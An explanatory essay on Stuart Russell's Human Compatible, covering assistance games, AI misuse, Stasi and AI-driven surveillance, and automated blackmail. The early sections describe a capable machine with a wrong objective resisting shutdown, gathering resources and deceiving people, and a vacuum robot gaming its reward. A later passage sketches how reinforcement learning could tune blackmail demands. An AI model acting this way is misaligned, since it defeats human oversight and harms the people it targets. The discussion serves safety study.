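# Misuse, surveillance and behavior control in Stuart Russell's Human Compatible (2019)

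## The book, its author and the machine it proposes

Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (2019) is a book for general readers about how people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves. Russell proposes machines that have no fixed goal, start out unsure what people want, and defer to people while they learn. The proposal addresses loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Near the end of the book, Russell concedes that it does not solve misuse, meaning harm that people deliberately cause with AI. His reason is that a bad actor (a person, group or state that wants to use AI to harm or dominate others) has an incentive to get round any safe design.

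### From a London gallery to a book

Russell is a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. According to the notes to the Mindscape podcast episode *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, he has a doctorate from Stanford, holds the Smith-Zadeh chair in engineering at Berkeley, is an honorary fellow of Wadham College, Oxford, and helped found Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Students of AI know him mainly for *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook that he and Peter Norvig first published in 1995. By Russell's own account, its final section, "What If We Do Succeed?", came to no firm conclusion.

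By 2013 he had come to think this might be the most important question facing humanity. That November he presented the idea at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in south London, to an audience of mostly retired people without scientific training. He offered five candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity: everyone dies, everyone lives forever, people learn to travel faster than light, a superior alien civilization arrives, or people invent superintelligent AI. He argued for the fifth, partly because it could bring about some of the others, and added that it might be the last event in human history. In April 2014 Russell repeated the line about the biggest event in a *Huffington Post* review of the film *Transcendence*, written with the physicists Max Tegmark, Frank Wilczek and Stephen Hawking. After that, he writes on page 4, he was publicly committed to the view that his own research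 field might endanger humanity.

Russell developed a technical answer over the next few years with colleagues and students at Berkeley. He presented its three principles in his April 2017 TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI*. Viking published the book on 8 October 2019.

### The standard model and what is wrong with it

Russell starts by defining people as intelligent to the extent that they can expect their actions to achieve their objectives. AI researchers applied this definition to machines, which have no objectives of their own, so people supply the objectives. In what Russell calls the standard model, people build a machine that optimizes, give it a fixed objective and let it run. He finds the same approach in control theory, where engineers minimize a cost function, and in statistics, operations research and economics.

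Suppose the designer of a robot vacuum cleaner rewards it for each act of cleaning up dirt. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this example, borrowed from Russell and Norvig's textbook, to show the flaw. The robot's best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, over and over. It is doing exactly what earns the reward, but the reward was a poor description of what the owner wanted.

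If a vacuum cleaner has a badly chosen reward, its owner notices, unplugs it and tries a better one. Russell argues in chapter 7 that this remedy worked only because machines were stupid and could affect little. A much more capable machine with a wrong objective would have reason to gather resources and to keep people from switching it off, since it would achieve nothing while off. Its optimal plan might include deceiving people for a while. None of this requires consciousness or malice. Russell's later essay *If We Succeed* (2022) allows that the standard model is still sound in the special case where people can state everything they care about that the machine could affect.

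### Three principles

The replacement Russell proposes on page 173 consists of three principles meant to guide designers, not laws for a machine to look up and obey.

1. The machine's only objective is to realize human preferences as fully as it can.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behavior is the ultimate source of information about them.

Russell uses "preferences" very broadly. Suppose a person could watch two films, each showing in enough detail a whole future life they might lead. They could say which life was better, or that the two were equally good. Preferences are whatever determines such choices, arbitrarily far into the future. Slides from January 2017 for Russell's talk *Provably Beneficial AI* still had "human values" in the first principle. In the book, Russell drops the word "values" because readers took it to mean that he would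 install a moral code of his own choosing. The machine is supposed to predict what each person would prefer, for billions of people if necessary, without adopting any of those preferences as its own.

The third principle ties preferences to observable behavior. Russell holds that a preference that made no difference to any choice, actual or hypothetical, would probably be meaningless. But people choose badly, so a machine has to allow for mistakes when it infers preferences from their choices.

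The argument about control depends mostly on the second principle, and a small calculation shows why. In the slides of Russell (2019), in a later version of *Provably Beneficial AI*, a robot has a plan whose value to the human, $U$, it does not know. It can act at once, which is worth $E[U]$ on average, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or wait and let the human decide. A human who knows $U$ will allow the plan when $U$ is positive and switch the robot off otherwise, so waiting is worth $E[\max(U,0)]$, which is never less than the other two. For example, if the human is equally likely to gain 2 units or lose 1 from the plan, acting is worth 0.5 and waiting is worth 1. The advantage vanishes if the robot is certain of $U$, as the standard model assumes, and shrinks if the human is a poor judge of $U$.

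Russell has results of this kind in mind when he writes of provably beneficial AI, meaning designs that can be proved, under stated assumptions, to make people better off. He calls the phrase "an aspiration rather than a promise" on page 184 and spends several pages explaining how proofs fail when their assumptions do not hold in the world. In his example, a digital protocol is secure on paper, but an attacker recovers the password by listening to the keyboard.

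### The assistance game

The mathematical form of the proposal is the assistance game, a model in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences, which it does not know at first and learns from the person's behavior. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two other Berkeley researchers defined it in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

Plain inverse reinforcement learning is older. A program watches someone act, assumes the actions are more or less optimal, and works out what reward they must be pursuing. The 2016 paper identifies two faults in using this alone. A robot that watches a person make coffee every morning should not come to want coffee itself. And a person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible, ignoring the robot, is a poor teacher; it would be better to explain the steps and show where the spare supplies are. So the authors turned the situation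 into a game with two players, a human H and a robot R:

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

- $S$ is the set of states the world can be in.
- $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ is the probability of the next state, given the present state and both actions.
- $\Theta$ is the set of possible reward parameters. One of them, $\theta$, describes what this human wants, and only the human observes it.
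- $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ is the reward, a single number that both players receive.
- $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ is the starting distribution over states and parameters, which both players know.
- $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards.

Play begins with a draw of $s_0$ and $\theta$ from $P_0$. At each step both players see the state, act, see each other's action and collect the same reward. The human's policy can depend on $\theta$. The robot's can depend only on the history of states and actions. The best pair of policies maximizes the expected discounted sum

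$$E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right].$$

Because the human and the robot share the reward, both gain when the human teaches and the robot learns, and nobody has to program in either behavior. The definition does not restrict $\theta$, so the human's aims could be vicious.

An example about office supplies shows how this teaching works. The paper introduces it, and Russell's 2019 slides work through it with numbers. In the book's examples the human is Harriet and the robot is Robbie. Harriet values a paperclip at $\theta$ dollars and a staple at $1-\theta$, and Robbie initially treats every value of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Harriet moves first and can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. Robbie then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If $\theta$ is 0.49 and Harriet is acting alone, she makes two staples, worth 1.02 dollars, rather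 than one of each, worth 1.00. But Robbie would take two staples as a sign that she prefers staples and make 90 more, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each, Robbie infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each. The total is then 51.00, about four dollars more, although her first move is worth two cents less. Calculating the break-even points shows that making one of each gives the highest total whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.446 and 0.554.

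The 2016 paper also proves that such a game reduces to a POMDP, a planning problem for a single actor who cannot see the whole state. The hidden state space has size $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$, and optimal play depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about $\theta$. The POMDP is much easier to solve than the general problem of two players with private information, which is doubly exponential, but it can still be very hard. The proof also assumes that the two players have agreed on their policies perfectly beforehand, which a buyer and a new robot have not done.

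### Where misuse stands in the book

Russell divides the book into three parts. Chapters 1 to 3 are about intelligence in people and machines, chapters 4 to 6 are about the problems it raises, and chapters 7 to 10 are about the new approach. Chapter 4, "Misuses of AI," begins on page 103, almost seventy pages before the principles. Russell opens it by warning that ill-intentioned people invent new misuses so quickly that the chapter will probably be out of date before it is printed.

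The chapter starts with "The automated Stasi", a section on machine surveillance named after the East German secret police. "Controlling your behavior" covers blackmail, tailored messages, fabricated video and state systems of reward and punishment. In "A right to mental security", Russell proposes a right to live in a largely true information environment. "Lethal Autonomous Weapons" covers machines that select and kill human targets. The chapter then moves on to the loss of jobs and of other human roles, harms that can occur without anyone intending them.

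After chapter 4, the book turns from misuse to other subjects. Chapter 5 is about machines that are too capable, chapter 6 covers the debate over whether to worry, and chapter 7 takes up the task of designing machines that never behave in ways that make people seriously unhappy. Misuse returns on page 253, in the last chapter, "Problem Solved?" The section, headed "Misuse", takes up little more than a page, between a discussion of regulation and one of people who grow feeble through dependence on machines. It deals with criminals, terrorists and rogue states that evade the rules on design, but not with surveillance or the manipulation of opinion, the first topics of chapter 4.

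The arrangement follows from Russell's aim. In the preface he says his focus is the problem of control, and at the end of chapter 7 he gives researchers a modest part in policy. He says they can warn about misuses such as surveillance and weapons, but their most useful contribution may be designing provably safe systems. Still, a reader who goes straight from chapter 4 to chapter 7 could easily mistake chapter 7 for the answer to chapter 4.

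### How misuse entered the argument

Russell included misuse in his talks more than four years before the book was published. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, held its first conference in Puerto Rico on 2–5 January 2015, as Galef (2015) reported in *AI Conference*, and the institute's program lists Russell as a speaker on the Saturday morning. His slides for that talk, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, include one headed "Misuse". On it, he notes that a machine's goals may match those of "a nefarious subgroup", compares the problem with synthetic biology and nuclear fission, and calls for robust security, regulation and possibly "counter-AI". All of these come up again in chapter 10. The book adds little to this outline of the problem and the available remedies, though the mathematics of assistance games had developed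 a great deal since the talk.

Russell addressed the subject intermittently in the following years. The abstract of his *Q & A* (2016) mentions misuse among several concerns, including inequality and autonomous weapons. The January 2017 slides don't discuss it, and the closest they come is a remark that humans are "nasty". Later in 2017 Russell returned to it with the short film *Slaughterbots*, released with the Future of Life Institute. The journalist Danny Fortson describes the film's palm-sized drones, which hunt down student protesters and congressmen.

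Other researchers were meanwhile treating misuse as a field in its own right. In February 2018 Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on forecasting, preventing and mitigating malicious uses of AI. Its 26 authors, who did not include Russell, came from the universities of Oxford and Cambridge, OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the security company Endgame, among other organizations. They sorted the threats into digital, physical and political security. Their starting point was how to hinder people who intend harm, whereas Russell began with how well-meaning designers could avoid disaster.

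In a long 2018 interview with Lex Fridman of MIT, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI announced in *Stuart Russell Featured in MIT Interview* (2018), Russell divided the ways AI could go wrong into loss of control, misuse and overuse. He thought research could deal with loss of control, but he called misuse partly a policing problem and partly a matter of what the profession teaches. He was already calling the villain in his example "Dr. Evil". In July 2019, three months before the book was published, the interviewer in the Psychology of Technology Institute's *Interview with Stuart Russell* asked him to explain what he had called the "Dr. Evil" problem.

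Russell's 2019 lecture slides end with the words "Remaining problems…" without naming the problems. In the last line of his slides for a September 2020 talk at TU Wien, the technical university in Vienna, he calls misuse and overuse "completely unsolved".

### Assistance games as a research method

The mathematics has advanced slowly. The 2016 reduction left a planning problem whose set of actions grows exponentially with the number of possible reward parameters. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed that exponential factor by using the fact that the human already knows everything relevant. Its method also works for humans who do not act perfectly rationally. Even so, test problems remained tiny for years, typically grids with about ten possible goals or fewer.

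The largest step since then is *AssistanceZero* (2025), by Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, again a Berkeley group that includes Russell. In a simplified version of the building game Minecraft, a human player sees the blueprint of a house, and an assistant has to help build the house without seeing the blueprint. The world is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells with ten block types, which gives more than 20,000 possible actions and over $10^{400}$ possible goals. The reward for a move is how much closer it brings the structure to the blueprint, so each correct block adds 1 and each wrong one subtracts 1.

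A standard reinforcement learning method, PPO, failed in this setting. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and reduced its reward, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues separated guessing from acting. Their network predicts which block belongs in each cell and what the human will do next, and a search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero uses those predictions to plan. During training, a program played the human's part by combining search with imitation of recorded play from only 18 sessions with five people.

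With this simulated human, AssistanceZero cut the number of building actions the human needed from 245 to 179 and built about 26% of the house itself. An assistant trained by imitating a human expert, comparable to one stage in the training of chatbots, built about 3%. The share of the house finished barely changed, so the benefit was saved effort. Real people then built the same house under each condition and rated the assistants' helpfulness on a five-point scale. The imitation-trained assistant scored 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and an expert human 4.0. Participants liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When they broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed the others.

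This is good evidence that assistance games can scale well beyond toy problems, but weaker evidence for the claims about safety. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the method removes the incentive to deceive that arises when a system is trained on people's approval, as most chatbots are. But they didn't compare it with a fully trained system of that kind, and a game about building houses gives an assistant little opportunity to deceive. Every human goal in the game was also harmless. They left language models to future work, but sketched a version that might work, in which chat messages are the actions, a written description of the user's task is $\theta$, and a second model judges whether the assistant has completed the task.

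Researchers took up parts of that plan in 2026. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) defines a "conversational assistance game", in which $\theta$ is an intention expressed in ordinary language and the assistant plans using a model of the user. Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, gave language models deliberately vague requests in shopping, coding and professional work. On average, the models identified the task the user had in mind only 22 to 32% of the time, and they tended to act too early. Further training helped, but they still did worse than people. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, found a class of assistance games that a robot can solve exactly, because a human who chooses an action to convey information can resolve the robot's uncertainty in one step.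 They demonstrated this on a simple block-building task, and still describe assistance games in general as intractable to solve exactly during play.

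## Automated surveillance, from the Stasi to language models

Russell's argument about surveillance, on pages 103 and 104 of *Human Compatible* (2019), is mostly about labor. A state that wants to know what everyone is doing has always needed many people to watch, listen and read. Russell expects machines to take over that work.

### The argument on pages 103 and 104

Russell's example is East Germany's Ministry for State Security, known as the Stasi, which protected the communist party's rule from 1950 until the state collapsed. Russell writes that it kept files on the great majority of households, monitored phone calls, read letters and hid cameras in apartments and hotels. It preferred destroying people psychologically to imprisoning or executing them.

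The German word for this was *Zersetzung*. *The Lives of Others* (Jedlitschka, 2012), an article about the Stasi's records, defines it as covert measures to demoralize people so that they would give up activities that might harm the state or the party. Officers spread distorted but partly true stories about a target. Students under suspicion lost the chance to go to university, and employees missed promotions or lost their jobs. Relatives of dissidents regularly got into trouble too, according to *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019).

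Russell writes that, by some estimates, more than a quarter of working-age adults were Stasi informants and the paper files came to twenty billion pages. Processing all this information and acting on it "began to exceed the capacity of any human organization."

Machines remove that limit in two stages. For years, intelligence agencies have used software that transcribes speech and picks out key words. This narrows the search, but if the software finds "bomb" in a phone call, someone still has to listen to learn whether the caller was reviewing a film. The second stage is software that understands what people are saying and doing, in speech, text or video. A regime that uses it for control could in effect assign every citizen a personal Stasi officer who watches them 24 hours a day.

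A note on page 306 gives an idea of the scale. Russell is estimating there how fast a machine could read all the world's books, and allows $10^{11}$ operations per page on Google hardware that performs about $10^{17}$ operations per second. Applied to the Stasi's supposed twenty billion pages, the same assumptions give

$$\frac{2\times10^{10}\times10^{11}}{10^{17}} = 2\times10^{4}\ \text{seconds},$$

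or about five and a half hours.

Russell refers readers to *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance* (2019), a report by Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union, for more on AI surveillance. Stanley writes mainly about video. Most security cameras used to store footage that nobody looked at unless something had happened. Video analytics software can analyze every feed live and flag particular people or unusual behavior. Stanley warns that people who know a machine is evaluating them will become cautious about ordinary things, even if it does so badly.

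Russell's argument also covers companies in relatively free countries, which collect and sell information about what people buy, what they do online, how they use electrical appliances, whom they call and text, where they work and how healthy they are. Phones and cars report people's locations, and cameras recognize their faces. Most of these records reveal little separately. But a phone that is at one address every night and another every working day probably belongs to someone whose name is in a housing or employment record. Once software has matched the phone to that name, it can add the person's purchases, contacts and travel. Russell expects this to produce a fairly complete picture of how people live, whom they like and how they will vote. It requires no informants, because people create the records by shopping, driving and carrying a phone.

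Russell doesn't mention on these pages that governments can buy the data companies collect, a connection between the two halves of the argument that became important in 2026.

### Correcting the figures

Russell's notes cite Wikipedia's article on the Stasi for the size of its workforce, and Cullen Murphy's *God's Jury* (2012), a book about the Inquisition, for the figure on its files. Both figures appear far too high.

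In 1989, according to Jedlitschka, the Stasi had 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial informants in a population of 16.4 million. Those informants could have been more than a quarter of working-age adults only if East Germany had fewer than 756,000 such adults. Even the estimated total for 1950 to 1989, a little over half a million informants, is much too small to make up a quarter of them. The British historian Timothy Garton Ash, who read the Stasi's file on him, put the share of adults with a direct connection to the secret police at one in fifty, according to the Kirkus review of his memoir, *The File*.

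Some historians consider even 189,000 too many. According to a paper of the Bundestag, the German parliament, Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk arrived at 109,000. He did so largely by leaving out about 33,000 registrations for people who supplied flats, addresses or telephones for secret work, and about 30,000 openly loyal citizens, many of whom dealt with the Stasi as part of their jobs. Researchers at the BStU, the agency that then kept the files, checked samples of both categories. Of 502 usable files on secret flats and buildings, 245 involved no recruited civilian. Of 144 loyal citizens registered in the district of Nordhausen, 43 had also reported on people they knew outside work. In the BStU's *Bericht über die Erhebungen zur Problematik der IMK und GMS* (2014), Roger Engelmann concluded that both categories belonged in the total. But he pointed out that the Stasi had been counting files, and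 that many informants' files had lain untouched in officers' steel cabinets for long periods.

Informants made up between 0.7 and 1.2% of East Germany's population. The surveillance effort was still extraordinary. Jedlitschka calculates that the Stasi had one full-time employee for every 180 citizens, compared with one KGB employee for every 595 Soviet citizens in 1990.

The book's figure of twenty billion pages is far too high for the files that survive. The Stasi Records Archive holds 111 kilometers of documents, including about 41 million file cards, so twenty billion pages would mean 180 pages per millimeter. Ordinary paper is about a tenth of a millimeter thick, so a millimeter holds about twenty pages with writing on both sides, and the archive holds at most about 2.2 billion. Jedlitschka also lists some 47 kilometers of documents on microfiche, which would raise the maximum to about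 3 billion if this was their length on paper. The 15,500 bags of torn documents would add only around 43 million sheets, based on the roughly 1.1 million that archivists recovered from the first 400 or so bags. The Stasi also destroyed files in 1989, but it would have had to destroy several times as much as survived for the book's figure to be right.

Two smaller claims need qualifying. The central card index covered about six million people, including a million West Germans and some people who had only undergone a routine security check. This is a large part of the population, but it doesn't show that most households had a file. Most ordinary East Germans had no telephone at home, so wiretaps mainly caught international calls and the conversations of people such as diplomats.

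A more serious problem for Russell's account is that the Stasi may not have had more information than it could handle. Jedlitschka rejects that explanation, arguing that the Stasi's system for storing and distributing information worked extremely well to the end. He blames the aging party leaders, who reacted too late to the reports they received and set no clear goals, and says that Stasi officers lost their motivation too. Other historians partly blame the Stasi's own bureaucracy. If Jedlitschka is right, a machine that read everything in 1989 would have sent more reports to leaders who were already failing to act on them.

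The argument about cost still holds after these corrections. Staff and informants together numbered 280,000, or 1.7% of the population. The same proportion of a country of 1.4 billion would be about 24 million. Few governments could recruit and manage that many people, but software that did most of the listening and reading would make comparable coverage affordable. The Stasi's head, Erich Mielke, told senior officers in 1967 that he planned to install computers, and the ministry later bought machines from the West German company Siemens.

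The corrected numbers are also some evidence that a regime doesn't need to watch everyone. Jedlitschka attributes much of the Stasi's power to the myth that it was everywhere. People couldn't tell who was reporting on them, so they were careful with everybody. About one informant per hundred people was enough for this.

### What the informants did to trust and earnings

The harm is hard to measure because the Stasi didn't place its informants at random. If people in heavily watched places trust each other less today, the surveillance may be the cause, or the Stasi may have sent more informants to places where people were already discontented.

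Lichter and colleagues dealt with this by using differences in surveillance between East Germany's districts. The 15 districts could not make their own laws, since all policy came from Berlin. But each Stasi district office decided how to watch its territory, and some recruited many more informants than others. Neighboring counties on either side of a district border therefore had much the same economy and the same laws, but could have very different numbers of informants.

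The economists compared such pairs. They also used the average informant density in the other counties of each district to isolate the part of a county's density that came from the district office's general policy. This reduces the influence of local conditions that might have attracted informants to one county. The data on trust, work and earnings came from a long-running German household survey. The economists assigned each respondent to the county where they lived in 1989 and followed them from then on, even if they later moved.

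On average, active informants made up 0.38% of a county's population, with a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points. The table shows the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in this share.

| Outcome after reunification | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | −0.10 standard deviations |
| Interest in politics | −0.26 standard deviations |
| Intention to vote | −4.5 percentage points |
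| Share of time unemployed | +1.4 percentage points |
| Probability of becoming self-employed | −1.6 percentage points |
| Monthly income of people in work | −84 euros |

The loss of income is about the same as that from 0.6 fewer years of schooling. Interest in politics was lower immediately after reunification, whereas the effects on income and unemployment appeared by the mid-1990s. This order fits the paper's explanation that damaged trust led to worse economic results.

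The finding depends heavily on the method. In a simple comparison of all counties, people in places with more informants trusted strangers slightly more. The relationship turned negative only when the authors compared neighbors across borders. They suggest that the Stasi had concentrated on places with more trust and better economic prospects, which would hide the damage in a simple comparison. This explanation is plausible, and the authors found no sudden differences in industry or population at the borders. Still, a reader who doubts the comparison of neighbors is left with little evidence of the damage. Siegloch also said in a press release from the research institute ZEW that the effects decline from one generation to the next.

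Automated surveillance might not do the same damage. Stasi informants were friends, colleagues and neighbors, so people had good reason to distrust those around them. Software that reads messages doesn't need a friend to betray anyone, so it might leave trust between neighbors intact while making people distrust their phones and their government. The fall in political interest could easily recur, though, since it requires only that people think it safer to keep out of politics. Lichter and colleagues could not separate the effect of being watched from the effect of being watched by acquaintances.

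### Facial recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used Chinese police purchases of facial recognition to study whether AI gives a government the control it is paying for. They collected 9,267 episodes of unrest (protests, political demands and threats) between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports. They then searched about three million government contracts and found 28,023 that public security agencies had signed with facial recognition companies. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

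When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, local police purchases of this technology rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the following quarter.

This makes the effect of the technology difficult to judge, because the places that buy most of it are the ones that expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather. Rain, thunder and wind affect whether people go out to protest, and no police department controls them. Starting from 18 weather measurements, and taking into account whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China on the same day, the authors predicted how favorable conditions were for unrest in each prefecture. They then asked whether favorable conditions led to less unrest in places where the police already had more AI. In simplified form, the model is

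$$\text{Unrest}_{it} = \beta_1 A_{i,t-1} + \beta_2 W_{it} + \beta_3\,(W_{it}\times A_{i,t-1}) + \text{controls},$$

where $W_{it}$ is how favorable the weather was in prefecture $i$ and quarter $t$, and $A_{i,t-1}$ is the amount of police AI bought up to the quarter before. In the basic version, $\beta_2$ is 0.92 and $\beta_3$ is −0.23. Where the police have an average amount of AI, a one-standard-deviation improvement in the weather raises unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where they have one standard deviation more AI, it raises unrest by only 0.69, about a quarter less.

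Facial recognition combined with high-resolution cameras reduced the effect of the weather by at least half, but cameras alone didn't reduce it. This is the best evidence for Russell's argument about the processing limit, since the police gained control only when they had software to process the pictures. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and banks, made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect more modern local government.

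The evidence has weaknesses. The basic estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level, though it reaches the 5% level when the analysis allows for the changing influence of population. Although the weather is random, the police's earlier AI purchases aren't, so prefectures that bought a lot of AI may have cracked down in other ways at the same time. The paper tests two such explanations, police hiring and local politicians' career incentives, and neither explains the result. It also states explicitly that it doesn't credit AI with most of China's political stability.

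Companies that won these contracts also benefited. Within two years of their first police contract following unrest, they had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%, many of them for commercial customers. They also became three times as likely to start exporting. So a government that buys AI to suppress protest may be funding better surveillance products that other governments can buy.

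### Language models as readers

Police can use facial recognition to identify who was in a square. Russell's personal Stasi officer would also have to understand what people said there, which software could do only to a limited extent in 2019. A language model can transcribe, translate and summarize a conversation, and compare it with other records. The police can also ask it questions in ordinary words, such as which people in a town have complained about the mayor and know each other. A keyword search would find only complaints containing the exact search terms, and would miss sarcasm.

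Some of the clearest evidence on China comes from OpenAI. In February 2025 it reported banning ChatGPT accounts that probably originated there. The users had asked for help debugging and writing sales material for a tool that searched social media for discussion of protests in Western countries. They said the tool sent reports to Chinese security services, but OpenAI couldn't confirm this. In October 2025 the company described another user, apparently connected to a government body, who wanted help with a proposal for tracking the travel of Uyghurs and others considered "high-risk" and comparing it with police records. These reports are good evidence of what people wanted to build, but weaker evidence that they put it into use. OpenAI also has no record of what governments do with openly available models that they run on their own computers.

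Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, trained a language model on large numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls and messages, according to a March 2025 investigation by *The Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*. The unit wanted a chatbot that could answer officers' questions about people under surveillance. The journalists could not establish whether the unit had begun using it. This is very close to what Russell described, except that the people under surveillance were not citizens of the state watching them.

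Axios reported in March 2025 that the US State Department was starting AI-assisted reviews of the social media accounts of tens of thousands of people on student visas. Officials planned to cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. "AI-assisted" doesn't necessarily mean that a language model read the posts. But such a program depends on judging what someone meant, and a student could have to leave the country because of a mistake.

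### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US Defense Department publicly disputed the use of language models on Americans. Anthropic had held a contract with the department since July 2025, but refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. Early in 2026 the department demanded that its suppliers permit any lawful use. Its officials said that they had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which they described as illegal, and that a private company should not decide how the military used a product it had paid for.

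Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a statement on February 26. His reasoning resembles the second half of Russell's argument and adds the missing connection. American agencies can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless, but AI can combine them into a picture of each person's life, across the whole population. On this view, a promise to obey the law offers limited protection, because the law was written when nobody could process that much data.

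The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that an adversary could use to sabotage American systems. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department that day. After criticism, it added wording to the agreement against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance with personal data bought from companies. Anthropic sued in March, and on March 26 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case.

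Both sides said they opposed mass surveillance of Americans, but they disagreed about what the term covers and who should decide. The department reasonably argued that elected governments and courts, not suppliers, should set limits on the military. But this is a better argument for passing a law on purchased data than for relying on existing law, which leaves the gap that Amodei described. A supplier's refusal is also a weak safeguard, because it applies to one company's models, and an agency can use a competitor's model or one whose weights anyone can download.

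### The case for surveillance, and what still limits it

Besides using AI against dissidents, governments use it to reduce crime, control traffic and monitor the environment, according to Beraja and colleagues. One product in their data helps parents find lost children. Surveillance can stop an attack before anyone is hurt, which punishment afterward cannot do. It may also be needed to enforce rules on AI itself. Neither of the two large studies measured benefits of this kind. Lichter and colleagues estimated the harm the Stasi did to people who lived under it, and Beraja and colleagues counted a fall in protest as success for the government, whatever the protesters were asking for.

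Supporters can also argue that machines make surveillance less intrusive. If software reads a million messages and shows an officer three, no person has seen the other 999,997. A Stasi officer reading letters could not offer that privacy. This is a serious argument, but it depends on what happens to the other messages. If the agency keeps them, a later government can change what counts as suspicious and have the software search them again, whereas rereading the Stasi's files would have taken thousands of people.

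Even a very accurate system also produces a great many false alarms when the people it is looking for are rare. Suppose a country the size of East Germany contains 2,000 people who are planning violence. Software correctly flags 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will then find 1,980 of the plotters, along with about 164,000 innocent people, so only 1.2% of its alerts will be correct. In general, if a fraction $p$ of the population are real targets, $d$ is the share of them the software detects and $f$ is the share of other people it wrongly flags, the proportion of correct alerts is

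$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d+(1-p)\,f}.$$

Even if the false alarm rate were cut to 0.1%, the model would still flag roughly eight innocent people for every plotter. A second model could check the first one's alerts, but this helps less if both make the same mistakes.

Poor records make this worse. The Stasi's own statistics included informants who had done nothing for years, and software that treated each registration as a working source would have repeated the error. Joining databases can also attach one person's debts or travel to someone else with the same name. An investigator who knows the family might notice the mistake, but a system that handles millions of people doesn't have that personal knowledge to draw on.

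Somebody also has to act on the alerts. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer officers in the year after buying facial recognition, but a larger share of the new recruits went into desk jobs. The software had replaced some patrols and created work for people who could interpret its output. Language models may reduce this desk work much faster than they reduce the time needed for interviews, arrests and searches.

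These limits protect people best where the police have to justify what they do. A police force that must show a court good reason for each search can't use 164,000 weak suspicions. But a government that wants to frighten people can use them, by questioning a few of the people it has flagged, keeping others out of university and letting everyone else wonder whether they are on the list. The Stasi punished dissidents' relatives without needing evidence against the relatives themselves.

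## Control by threat and reward: blackmail, behavior scores and autonomous weapons

In *Human Compatible*, Russell says the next step after surveillance is to use what it reveals to change people's behavior (p. 104). Some of the methods he describes work by persuasion. Others work by threat and reward: blackmail, official scores for good conduct, and weapons that select their own targets. Blackmailers, officials and soldiers have always had this kind of power, but exercising it took many people. Russell again worries that machines will take over the work.

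### Blackmail that learns from its victims

On pages 104 and 105, Russell describes a blackmail program that monitors what people say, write or do until it detects someone doing something they shouldn't. It then writes to that person to try to extort as much money as possible. A government or a spy can use it to demand obedience or secrets instead.

Russell expects such programs to improve rapidly because money is a perfect reward signal for reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and repeats the ones that earn a higher number. Usually a designer has to invent that number and may get it wrong, as with the robot vacuum cleaner. For a blackmail program, the number is the money collected, which is exactly what the blackmailer wants. Suppose 30% of victims pay when the program demands 1,000 dollars, 10% pay when it demands 5,000, and 1% pay when it demands 20,000. The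 average takings are 300, 500 and 200 dollars per victim, so the program will settle on 5,000 without needing any information about why people pay.

Payment is a less perfect signal than Russell suggests, though. Few victims pay, and those who do may take days. A refusal doesn't show whether the demand was too high, the threat was unconvincing or the victim went to the police. The program would need a great many victims to learn much. If the aim is political control, there is no payment to count, so somebody has to judge whether the victim obeyed.

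Russell writes that early in 2015 he suggested to a computer security expert that automated blackmail might soon be feasible. The expert laughed and said it was already happening. The book's only named example is Delilah, malware from July 2016 that Russell calls the first widely publicized blackmail bot.

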